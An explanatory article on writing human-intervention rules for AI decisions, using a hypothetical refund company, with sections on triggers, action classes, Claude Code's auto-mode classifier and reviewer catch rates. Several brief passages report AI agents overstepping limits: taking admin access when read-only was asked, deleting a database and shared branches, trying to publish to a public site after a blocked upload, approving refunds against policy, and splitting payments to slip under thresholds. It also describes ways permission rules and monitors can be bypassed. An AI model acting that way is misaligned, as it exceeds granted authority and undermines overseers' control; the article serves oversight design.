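# Specifying in Advance When a Human Must Step In on an AI Decision

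## What an intervention rule contains and why it is written beforehand

Human oversight of an AI system means that people supervise what the system decides or does and can change or stop it. Organisations that use AI for decisions usually promise some form of oversight. An intervention rule makes that promise specific by stating when a case must go to a person, called the overseer or reviewer, and what happens then. The rule is written down and fixed before the system goes into service. Escalating a case means holding the decision and sending it to the reviewer.

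A hypothetical company uses an AI system to settle 10,000 refund requests a day. The system gets 3% of them wrong, and these 300 errors cost the company an average of 200 euros each, or 60,000 euros a day. A person can check a request in 4 minutes at a cost of 4 euros. Checking every request would take 667 hours a day, the work of more than 80 full-time employees, and cost 40,000 euros. This would save more than it cost only if reviewers stopped more than two thirds of the errors. The company therefore has to decide which requests a person must check.

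Research offers no standard intervention rule. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of studies on running machine-learning systems, finds that constant expert checking raises costs and wears reviewers out, and it recommends selective oversight. It lists three questions as open: when a person should step in, which cases should come first and who should review them. Each organisation has to decide these for itself.

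### The parts of a rule

A usable rule has eight parts. The trigger is the condition that sends a case to a person, and the threshold is the numerical value at which the trigger fires. The other parts cover who reviews, what the reviewer sees, how long the reviewer has, what the reviewer may do, what the system does when nobody answers in time (the default on silence), and who may change the rule. For large payments, the refund company might write this:

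| Part | Rule for large refunds |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The system is about to pay a refund above the threshold |
| Threshold | 1,000 euros (about 100 cases a day expected) |
| Reviewer | The refunds officer on shift, with the shift lead as deputy |
| Information shown | The amount, the order, the customer's message and photos, the system's reasons, and the trigger that fired |
| Time allowed | Four working hours from escalation |
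| Powers | Approve, change the amount, refuse, ask the customer for more evidence, or suspend all refunds of this type |
| Default on silence | The money stays on hold and the case passes to the shift lead |
| Changes to the rule | The head of customer operations only, in writing, with a date and a reason |

The rule should include the expected number of cases because a threshold alone doesn't show how much work it creates. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly states that a percentage does not define an operating policy without the number of human cases behind it. Here, 100 cases at 4 minutes each take just under seven hours, roughly one person's workday. The same guide requires a named owner for each decision, since no one is accountable for the outcome of an escalation that isn't sent to a specific person.

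The rule should define the reviewer's powers with equal care. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) states that a person must be able to inspect the evidence, reject or modify a plan, pause the system, withdraw its access and restore a safe state. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), recommends that the system deny the action when it cannot reach a human supervisor. For a refund, this means holding the money, not refusing the customer's request. For changes to the rule, *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes a layered arrangement in which individual projects can adjust their own settings but cannot override limits the organisation has set.

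### Before, during or after the action

The large-refund rule makes the system wait for approval. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes this wait in its definition of escalation, in which the system suspends its work until the approver responds. An organisation can also let the system act while a person monitors it and can stop it, or have someone review a sample of decisions afterwards.

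Of these arrangements, only approval beforehand reliably prevents an irreversible harm. A person who monitors outgoing refunds has to notice a bad transfer before the money leaves, which may happen within seconds. Monitoring works better for slow or staged actions, such as a price change that reaches one shop at a time. Review afterwards comes too late for a payment that the company cannot recover, and Zhu and Cai say that a system that consults a person only after an irreversible action offers "notification rather than control". Such review can still correct a reversible mistake and help to prevent the next one.

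*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates approval the strongest and slowest form of control, but warns that at high volume it decays into rubber-stamping, which means approving without a review that could have changed the outcome. It recommends layering the forms of control by stakes and keeping individual approval for cases above a set value or involving vulnerable people. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a philosophical paper on the roles people play in running AI systems, goes further, arguing that a person who must approve every output is one more component of the process and that a merely formal approval gives no meaningful oversight. It describes an overseer as someone whom the process can normally run without and who can still step in. The refund rule comes close to that description because 9,900 requests a day go through without anyone's involvement, and the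 officer who receives the other 100 knows why each has arrived.

### Three kinds of trigger

The rule for large refunds relies on an action class, a group of actions that the company treats alike because of what they do. A trigger can also rest on a confidence score, a number the system gives for how likely its output is to be right, or on an anomaly, an event or pattern that departs from the normal run of cases. Each kind catches errors that the other two let through:

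- A customer returns a laptop and claims 1,400 euros. The system scores its approval at 99% and the request looks like hundreds of others, but the parcel contains a different, broken machine. Only the action class, a refund above 1,000 euros, sends the case to a person.
- A customer asks for 60 euros in a message that could mean a return or an exchange. The sum is small and muddled messages arrive every day. The system's score of 55% is the only warning.
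- Forty new accounts each claim 45 euros within an hour for the same model of blender, with near-identical photos. Every claim is small and every score is above 95%. The fraud shows only in the count.

Published lists of triggers often leave one kind out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over several steps by using software tools), gives a compact formula:

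$$\text{escalate} \iff p_{\text{success}} < \tau \;\lor\; \text{action} \in A_{\text{irreversible}} \;\lor\; \text{cost} > B$$

Here $p_{\text{success}}$ is the estimated chance that the action succeeds, $\tau$ the confidence threshold, $A_{\text{irreversible}}$ the set of irreversible actions and $B$ the sum that the system may spend alone. The sign $\lor$ means "or", so any one condition is enough. If the company counts small refunds as reversible, the forty blender claims meet none of the three conditions. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* names two main triggers, repeated failure at a task and high-risk actions such as large refunds, but neither would catch the muddled 60-euro request on the first attempt. IMDA's list includes atypical behaviour, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median, but treats a confidence score as information for the reviewer, not a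 trigger. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) has the fullest set, which combines uncertainty thresholds, high-stakes flags, novelty conditions and indicators that an agent is drifting off course.

A confidence trigger works only if the system's scores are calibrated and someone has built a way to hand cases to a person, and a company cannot assume either. Calibrated scores match the system's accuracy, so that, for example, about 90% of the outputs scored at 90% are right. An overconfident system's scores would rarely fall below the threshold, however often it erred. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a system with no explicit handover mechanism may detect high uncertainty and continue anyway.

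### How a rule fails

A rule can fail by leaving a harmful case with the system or by escalating a harmless one (a false alarm). Moving the threshold makes one failure rarer and the other more common. Escalation also achieves nothing unless the reviewer notices the error. The catch rate is the share of wrong decisions shown to a reviewer that the reviewer stops or corrects. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence or to miss what the machine did not flag, lowers the catch rate. Alert fatigue also lowers it, as reviewers pay less attention to alerts or approval requests when these pile up and most are harmless.

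Suppose the refund company uses all three kinds of trigger and they escalate 600 cases a day, of which 150 are wrong and 450 are false alarms. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors they see, they stop 90 a day, which saves 18,000 euros. The review costs 2,400 euros, so the company gains 15,600 euros. Checking all 10,000 requests at the same catch rate would stop 180 errors and save 36,000 euros, but the review would cost 40,000 euros, a net loss of 4,000. Selective review is the better choice financially, but it still leaves 210 errors a day, because the triggers miss 150 and reviewers approve 60.

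The EDPS distinguishes "meaningful" from "effective" oversight, which helps to sort these failures. Oversight is meaningful when a person takes an active part that improves the system's decisions, and has the standing to do so, rather than merely completing a formality. It is effective when the person's involvement has a tangible good effect on outcomes, specifically by preventing or limiting harm, promoting fairness and making decisions more reliable. Both definitions refer to better decisions, but the first emphasizes the person's role and the second emphasizes results. For example, a refunds officer who studies each large claim and is free to refuse it has a real role, but prevents little harm if nearly all the wrong decisions concern small claims. An inspector could judge the officer's role by looking at the job, but would need to count outcomes to discover how little harm the work prevents.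 A rule is binding when it meets both standards, which means that its trigger fires when it should, the action waits, and the reviewer can and does change outcomes.

### The case for fixing rules before deployment

One reason to write rules early is that people under pressure want to loosen them. In the week after a holiday, the refund queue doubles, customers complain, and a shift manager would like to raise the threshold to 3,000 euros until things calm down. If the rule reserves this decision for someone outside the shift, the manager has to ask, and there is a record of the answer. As an example of what can happen without clear rules, the EDPS describes an algorithm that Poland's employment service used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Client advisors had formal authority to override it but no clear guidelines on when or how to do so, and some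 local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

Before each Apollo flight, NASA's managers, crew, flight controllers and contractors agreed on flight mission rules, which set out what to do when something went wrong and who had the authority to do it (Keyser, *Apollo Experience Report*, 1974). Keyser argued that failing to act because nobody knew who was responsible could be as disastrous as taking the wrong action.

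Writing rules early also leaves time to test them. About 90 days before lift-off, Apollo crews and controllers began to work through the rules in simulations, and they often found that a rule could not work because time or data ran short. For Apollo 11, flight controllers at first required unbroken telemetry, the measurements radioed from the spacecraft, throughout the lunar module's descent to the Moon. The crew thought voice contact was enough for part of it. Simulations persuaded both sides that constant data was not essential, provided that controllers had enough for each decision to continue. The final rule called for an abort if telemetry was lost in the earlier part of the powered descent, but for continuing the landing if it was lost in the last stretch before touchdown. A refund company can run a similar test at far less expense by applying its draft rule to last month's requests.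 If the 1,000-euro threshold produces 400 cases a day instead of 100, the company finds out before the rule affects staff or customers.

Accountability is the third reason. After an operator misses an alert, the EDPS would have investigators ask why the organisation allowed an unmanageable load of alerts and why its procedures did not guide the operator in time. Investigators can answer these questions much more easily with a dated rule and a record of who changed it. Without a dated rule, people tend to blame whoever was on shift.

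The main objection to writing rules beforehand is that they cover only the cases their writers imagined, and staff may come to treat everything else as safe. Apollo partly supports this objection. Keyser reports that NASA had analysed about 80% of in-flight problems in advance and documented a response. Controllers solved the other 20% by the same reasoning they had used to write the rules, but Keyser thought this less desirable because it left little or no time to test the solution. In *Toward Enabling Safe Earth-Independent Mission Operations*, Wu, Parisi and colleagues count 362 anomalies on the crewed Apollo missions, of which 35 required urgent diagnosis by a specialist. When lightning struck Apollo 12 just after launch, the alarms pointed to a complete electrical failure. A flight controller happened to recognise the scrambled readings from an earlier test and knew which unit to switch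 to its secondary power source.

An anomaly trigger answers part of the objection, because the people writing it do not have to predict the event. They only have to describe normal conditions and a departure large enough to matter, such as three times the usual hourly claims for any product. The blender fraud would set off that trigger even if nobody at the company had thought of it. Planned revision addresses some of the rest of the objection. In *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems and keeping them under review, escalation rules are part of the authorisation to deploy, which expires and must be renewed. IMDA adds events that should prompt an earlier review of changes, including a model update, a shift in the business, degraded performance and a new legal requirement.

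These measures only partly answer the objection. An anomaly trigger responds only to quantities someone chose to measure, so it will miss a new kind of fraud that leaves those quantities unchanged. The refund company also lacks NASA's round-the-clock specialists, and its reviewers have 4 minutes per case. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore advises organisations to sample unflagged cases as well as flagged ones after deployment. The refund company can then look for errors its triggers missed and account for them in the next version of the rule.

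## Choosing the actions that always need a person

An action class is the easiest trigger to define before deployment because a company can already list what its system can do. Deciding which actions belong in the class is harder. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes a severity scale for AI agents based on whether anything can restore the earlier state, whether the effect reaches someone other than the user, and whether the action gives another party lasting access. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) uses five properties, including the severity of the harm and whether an adversary can shape the inputs. It ranks reversibility highest because reversibility "converts an error into a cost".

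### Five questions about each action

A company that deals with customers can ask whether it could undo the action, how much harm a mistake would do, who would bear that harm, whether the effects would reach outside the organisation, and whether the action would change anyone's legal position.

Reversibility is a matter of degree. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into twelve classes. It rates a draft as fully reversible, a case note as reversible, a message to a customer as hard to reverse and a payment as irreversible. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) uses five classes, R0 to R4, and by default its software asks a person about any action rated R2 or higher. It treats each rating as a declared promise of recovery, so if a company rates a deletion as reversible because it has backups, the rating is only as reliable as the backups. The company should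 test any undo before relying on it, because there may be no time to improvise. The accountancy body ICAEW lists a case in which an AI agent deleted a company database in nine seconds at PocketOS, which makes car-rental software.

The choice depends on the size of the harm as well as on reversibility. If every payment is irreversible and every irreversible action needs a person, every refund the company grants will go to the queue. Considering size separates the 1,400-euro laptop from the 45-euro blender. Size also matters for actions the company can put right. *Can You Undo It?* points out that a mistake can do serious harm before any compensation arrives.

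The company's own figures don't reliably show who is harmed. When the system wrongly refuses a 300-euro claim, the customer loses the money and the accounts show a saving. Effects outside the organisation should be considered separately, because the company can change its own records but cannot recall an email or make a stranger delete a file.

It is easy to overlook that a message can have legal effect. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline's chatbot told a customer he could claim a bereavement fare up to 90 days after the flight. The airline refused the claim, and a Canadian tribunal held it liable for what the chatbot had said.

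### Why a high confidence score does not exempt an action

A confidence score carries no information about what happens if the output is wrong. Let $p$ be a calibrated score, $L$ the loss from a wrong action, $c$ the reviewer's catch rate and $r$ the cost of a review. A review pays for itself when

$$c\,(1-p)\,L > r$$

If reviewers catch 60% of errors and each review costs 4 euros, skipping the review at a score of 99% is worthwhile only if the possible loss is below about 667 euros. Reviewing the laptop claim costs 4 euros and saves 8.40 euros on average.

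This calculation depends on the score, which is based only on the information the system has, and people who commit fraud, like the laptop customer, choose what information to give it. Some actions also require authority, however accurate the system is. The system may be right that a customer deserves an exception to the refund policy and still have no authority to grant one.

### Sorting the actions into four groups

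The company should start by listing everything the system can do, based on its tools and permissions rather than its job description, because agents sometimes take more access than the job requires. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which Anthropic's coding agent, asked to set up read-only access to billing data, chose a role with full administrative control.

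Next, someone marks each action from 0 (no concern) to 2 (serious) on the five questions and assigns it to a group:

- **Never:** the system has no permission to do it, and a reviewer cannot grant permission from the queue.
- **Ask first:** the system holds the action and escalates it.
- **Act and log:** the system acts at once and leaves a record that a person can sample and correct.
- **Act:** the system acts, and nobody reviews it separately.

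An action's highest mark should decide its group, because a total could hide one serious problem among four low marks. In the refund company's list, any 2 means "ask first", a highest mark of 1 means "act and log", and all zeros mean "act". The company gives a 2 for size when a single mistake could cost more than 1,000 euros.

| Action | Undo | Size | Who bears it | Reach | Legal effect | Group |
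|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the order and the customer's photos | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Act |
| Refund up to 1,000 euros to the card used for the purchase | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Act and log |
| Refuse a claim of up to 1,000 euros and offer a recheck by a person | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Act and log |
| Refund more than 1,000 euros | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Ask first |
| Promise a refund that the published policy does not allow | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Ask first |
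| Raise its own refund limit | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never |

The last row is an exception to the scoring rule. Its marks would put it in "ask first", but that would let a refunds officer approve a change to an intervention rule that only the head of customer operations may change. "Never" therefore suits actions that would weaken the other rules, even if the actions are easy to reverse.

"Ask first" also requires that the action can wait. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If the review takes longer, the organisation has to either let the system act without individual approval or not automate the action.

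The list also needs a default for actions that nobody thought of. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that blocks whatever matches a "deny" rule, passes whatever matches an "allow" rule and sends everything else to a person. With this default, an action missing from the list goes to review instead of running unsupervised.

The company can test its list against past incidents. The refund company's file might contain the laptop fraud, a week in which the system granted hundreds of small refunds against policy, and a thief who took over customers' accounts and had 300-euro refunds sent to a new bank account. The list would stop the laptop refund. It would let the small refunds through because each one falls under "act and log", and stopping the run would take an anomaly trigger. According to Digital Today, an IBM vice-president described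 a similar failure, in which a customer-service agent ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own. The thefts show that the list needs another row. A refund to an account that the customer did not use for the purchase is hard to recover and may rob the real customer, so it belongs in "ask first".

If the three "ask first" classes produce 100, 20 and 30 cases a day, reviewing them takes ten hours and costs 600 euros. The company should therefore test the list on ordinary requests as well as incidents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test on both. Anthropic keeps a log of cases in which its agent went beyond what a user wanted, such as deleting shared branches of code after misreading an instruction. Its automatic check let through 17% of 52 real actions of this kind and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. With only 52 such actions, the true rate for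 the 17% figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

### How far reviewers agree on what is risky

The marks in the table are judgments, and another scorer might give different ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, measured this kind of disagreement on 125 actions that a coding agent might take. A language model played three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, and each reviewer labelled every action as safe, needing approval or needing to be blocked.

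Their agreement came to 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - \bar{P}_e}{1 - \bar{P}_e}$$

Here $\bar{P}$ is the chance that two reviewers, picked at random, gave the same action the same label. $\bar{P}_e$ is the chance that they would have matched if they had labeled at random in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose that half of all labels were "safe", 30% "approval" and 20% "block". Chance alone would then produce 38% agreement, and a kappa of 0.52 would correspond to about 70% agreement. People usually call a kappa of this size moderate.

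Most of the disagreement concerned how much risk to tolerate. The pragmatic persona called 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. Agreement between these two, measured by kappa, was 0.42, compared with 0.71 between the cautious and compliance personas.

The figure does not show how much human reviewers would agree. Turan presents the personas as a stand-in for people, and their instructions gave them different attitudes to risk, so some disagreement was built in. Turan also chose mostly hard cases, including disguised commands and harmless ones that look alarming, so agreement on everyday actions would probably be higher. Still, the result is a good reason not to leave the list to one person. At the refund company, two or three people could mark the actions separately, compare their marks and have the head of customer operations settle the differences in writing.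 Reviewers would then not have to decide what counts as risky in each case.

### The Singapore Consensus

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities, has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. In its tenth principle, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) accept that people cannot approve every step of a long task. They call instead for "structured human decisions at defined intervention points", matched to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. The developer builds in a way for the agent to pause and ask, and the organisation using the agent decides how closely to supervise each action.

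The companion report finds similar tiers in existing products. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a simple approval or hand control back so that a person can change the details. Developers have chosen similar designs, but these examples do not show that the designs prevent harm. The principle also sets no thresholds.

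Bengio and colleagues also want approval requirements to be relaxed as an agent proves reliable. For some actions, this would take a very long record. If a system makes no errors in $n$ independent cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. By the earlier formula, further reviews would cost more than they save after around 630 faultless refunds of 1,400 euros, and the refund company handles that many large claims in about a week. If a wrong deletion of order records would cost 500,000 euros, the same calculation requires 225,000 faultless deletions. The refund record is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people were checking the refunds at the time, and fraudsters may behave differently once the checks stop.

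### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands, change files and use the network on a programmer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user before most of these actions. Anthropic found that users approve nearly every request, and in August 2026 it began to make auto mode the default. In this mode, a second AI model, called the classifier, checks actions instead of the user.

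The user's own rules apply first. The agent may then read files and edit the project it is working on, with a few exceptions, and most other actions go to the classifier. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier's default blocks include:

- downloading code and running it
- sending sensitive data to outside addresses
- changing live systems or their databases
- deleting cloud storage in bulk
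- granting access rights
- permanently destroying files that existed before the session
- force-pushing, which overwrites the shared history of a project

The user can lift most of these blocks by asking for the exact action. In Anthropic's example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, but "clean up the repo" does not. Permission normally covers one action, so the next force-push needs a new request. The classifier never approves anything under a "hard deny" rule, whatever the user says. The built-in hard deny covers data exfiltration, such as sending code or passwords to an outside party, and organisations can add their own. A hard deny restricts only the agent in auto mode, so the user can still switch modes or run the command themselves.

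After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses until the user approves the action in question by hand. Users cannot change either limit. The pause is useful because repeated blocks may mean that the agent is trying to do something the user does not want, although Anthropic says the usual cause is missing information about the user's systems. If the agent is running unattended and cannot ask anyone, it skips the blocked action and carries on with its other work.

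Most blocked actions never reach a person. A team that wants a person to decide every time has to write an "ask" rule, which forces a prompt even in auto mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### A class fixed by law

The EU AI Act makes human review mandatory for one class of action. Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, such as finding a person's name by comparing a street-camera image with a database of faces. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the organisation using the system may not act on a match, however high its score, until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

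Recital 73, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, justifies the requirement by the significant consequences of a wrong match. It allows the two people to come from different organisations and one of them to be the system's operator. If each independently caught 60% of wrong matches, only 16% would get past both. The word "separately" matters because the second person would add less protection if they saw the first one's answer and tended to go along with it.

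The two-person rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are some of the most obvious uses of the technology, so the exception could exempt much of what the rule would otherwise cover. The rule also does not cover checks that a person is who they claim to be, such as unlocking an account with one's face. The European Commission also excludes a camera at a stadium entrance that checks for banned spectators, because people actively step in front of it. The rule does not yet apply to any system. The National Law Review reports that a July 2026 amendment moved the date for this group of systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

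### How classes go wrong

A category of permitted actions can be so broad that it allows almost anything. Many Claude Code users had told the agent that it could run any command beginning with "python". Since the agent can write a Python program and run it, this allowed almost any action. Auto mode suspends such rules and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a project's tests. At the refund company, an "act" class for goodwill payments would have the same flaw, because the system could describe any refund as goodwill. The company should define the class by its effect, money leaving the company, rather than by a label the system chooses.

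Narrow rules can miss actions they are meant to catch. For example, a Claude Code rule that requires approval for commands beginning with "git push", which uploads code, misses the command when an option comes between "git" and "push". A long list of exact rules is also hard to maintain, while overly broad categories delay safe actions, as *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* notes.

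Splitting a large action into small ones gets around any threshold that applies to one action at a time. Two refunds of 700 euros on the same laptop order both fall under "act and log". This can happen without fraud, because an agent trying to finish its task may find that smaller payments go through. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* attributes the weakness to software that evaluates each request without keeping track of earlier ones. The severity scale in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* has a level for sequences, but only for those in which each step is more severe than the last, such as copying data out and then deleting it, so two equal refunds would not qualify. The refund company can apply its 1,000-euro threshold to the running total for each order, customer and receiving account over 30 days. That would catch the split laptop refund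 but not the forty blender claims, which came from forty different accounts.

Finally, whether an action is harmful can depend on its destination. Uploading code to a team's private repository is routine, but uploading it to a public one may reveal trade secrets. Auto mode therefore checks the destination as well as the command. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier blocked it. When the classifier cannot establish whether a repository is public, it does not block the upload for that reason alone and relies on its other rules, according to Anthropic's documentation. The refund company's system may send a customer's photo of a parcel label to the carrier, but it should not attach the photo to a public reply to a review. The company's list therefore needs a separate row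 for each destination, with "ask first" for any that the system cannot identify.

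## How often reviewers catch a wrong AI output

The value of an escalation depends on the catch rate, which the refund company has so far assumed to be 60%. In experiments that used deliberately wrong AI outputs, people usually corrected about 20% to 60% of them, depending on the task and their experience. They also overturned outputs that were right, which the company has not accounted for in its calculations.

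### Doctors working with a failing system

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors notice when an AI system breaks down. Their 48 participants included 18 final-year medical students and 19 doctors in their first years of practice. Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation for each recording. The instructions gave the system's accuracy in validation as 96%.

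The researchers had edited the recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block they also paired each sound with the image of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were right only when they rejected the recommendation. They therefore caught 58% of the wrong recommendations in that block. Random guessing would have caught 50%.

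Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they judged. The other half recorded their own answer first, then saw the recommendation and could change their mind. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, since it makes people think before they can rely on the AI. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help, but in the last block the participants who judged first got 52% right, compared with 65% for the others. They scored lower because they replaced correct answers with the AI's wrong ones; their first answers had not become less accurate as the system failed.

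After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Participants who judged first lost confidence in their own diagnoses sooner than they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% made participants doubt themselves instead of the system. A company therefore cannot count on its reviewers to report that a system is getting worse.

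The experiment was artificial in ways that could bias the result in either direction. Participants had no patient in front of them and little other information, and a real system's accuracy would rarely fall to zero within 40 cases. The blocks always came in the same order, and the mismatched images may have confused people, so the experiment can't show how much of the last block's result came from the wrong recommendations alone. But doctors in a hospital face fatigue, time pressure and competing tasks, which probably make errors harder to catch.

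### Wrong advice and missing warnings

An earlier experiment found much lower catch rates. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct; 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that the least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong. Sánchez cautions that the AI was simulated, that it erred far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the ratings.

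Reviewers can also miss a problem because the AI did not flag it. Sánchez describes a 2026 study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that eye tracking showed the readers looked at these cases less often and for less time when they had the AI prompts. The test set contained far more AI errors than normal screening would, so the drop may not be the same size in practice. Still, a refunds officer who sees a note about one problem in a claim may look less carefully for others.

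Language models add fluent reasoning to their answers, which could make errors more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the doctors in both groups chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

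In the trial's preprint, doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages cover six cases, and both groups received sound advice on three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap in reasoning scores on the other three was about 23 points.

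### When reviewers overturn a correct answer

Reviewers can also do harm by intervening. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people with some experience of buying or assessing used cars whether the prices in advertisements were reasonable. An AI system gave its opinion on each price, and the researchers chose the advertisements so that it was right in exactly 75% of cases. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of cases. They rejected a right answer in 20.8% of cases and a wrong one in 9.7%, so about two thirds of their interventions made the result worse. Their final accuracy was between 62% and 67%, depending on what the screen showed, compared with the 75% they would have reached by always accepting the AI's answer.

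*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found that clinicians diagnosing autism also did better when the AI was right than when it was wrong. Their confidence did not vary with the AI's accuracy, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether a decision is sound.

| Task | Reviewers | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Least experienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
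| Mammograms | Most experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Autism diagnosis | Clinicians | 62.5% | 40.0% |
| Car prices | People with some car-buying experience | 72% | 39% |
| Heart sounds, last block | Doctors and final-year students | No such cases | 58% |

The rows are not a ranking, because the tasks differ in difficulty and in how many answers a guesser could choose from.

The rule for when a review pays for itself therefore needs another term. Let $w$ be the share of correct decisions that a reviewer wrongly overturns and $M$ the loss each time this happens. With $p$ as the chance that the AI is right, $c$ the catch rate, $L$ the loss from a wrong decision and $r$ the cost of a review, the condition becomes

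$$c\,(1-p)\,L - w\,p\,M > r$$

The refund company's queue of 600 escalated cases has the same share of errors as the car experiment, with 150 wrong decisions and 450 right ones. Reviewers who performed like the car buyers would correct 58 errors a day and overturn 125 correct decisions. If overturning a correct decision also costs 200 euros, the company would lose about 15,700 euros a day instead of gaining 15,600. Refunds officers should do better, since they can look up orders and delivery records. But even if they catch 60% of the errors, the review pays for itself only if they overturn fewer than 78 of the 450 correct decisions, or about 17%.

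The margin is much smaller when the AI is nearly always right. For the 1,400-euro refund with a score of 99%, a review was worth 4.40 euros after subtracting its cost. If a wrongful refusal costs as much as a wrongful payment, refusing one honest customer in 300 would cancel that gain. Asking a doubtful customer for more evidence is much cheaper. If the delay costs 20 euros, officers could ask more than a fifth of honest customers and the review would still be worth more than it costs. This is a good reason for the rule to let officers ask for more evidence.

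People often keep their own answer when an AI disagrees, even when the AI is right, which seems to contradict automation bias. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgments on subjects from skin cancer to deepfakes. People who disagreed with correct AI advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while those who disagreed with wrong advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. The 80% is higher than the catch rates in the table partly because it leaves out everyone who had made the same mistake as the AI. Teams answering quiz questions in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) also erred more often by ignoring good advice (3.9% of their chances to benefit) than by giving up a correct answer (1.7% of the time).

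Both kinds of mistake can come from the same weakness. Berger and colleagues separate a person's general willingness to take advice from the ability to tell good advice from bad. They measure the ability with a statistic from signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of correct advice that people adopt when they disagree with it, $F$ is the share of wrong advice that they adopt, and $z$ converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A person who cannot tell correct advice from wrong advice scores 0. Someone who adopts 84% of the correct advice and 16% of the wrong advice scores about 2. The pooled figures of 34% and 20% give roughly 0.4. When reviewers are this weak at telling correct advice from wrong, asking them to be more sceptical mostly means that they accept less wrong advice but reject more correct advice.

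### Harsh errors and generous errors

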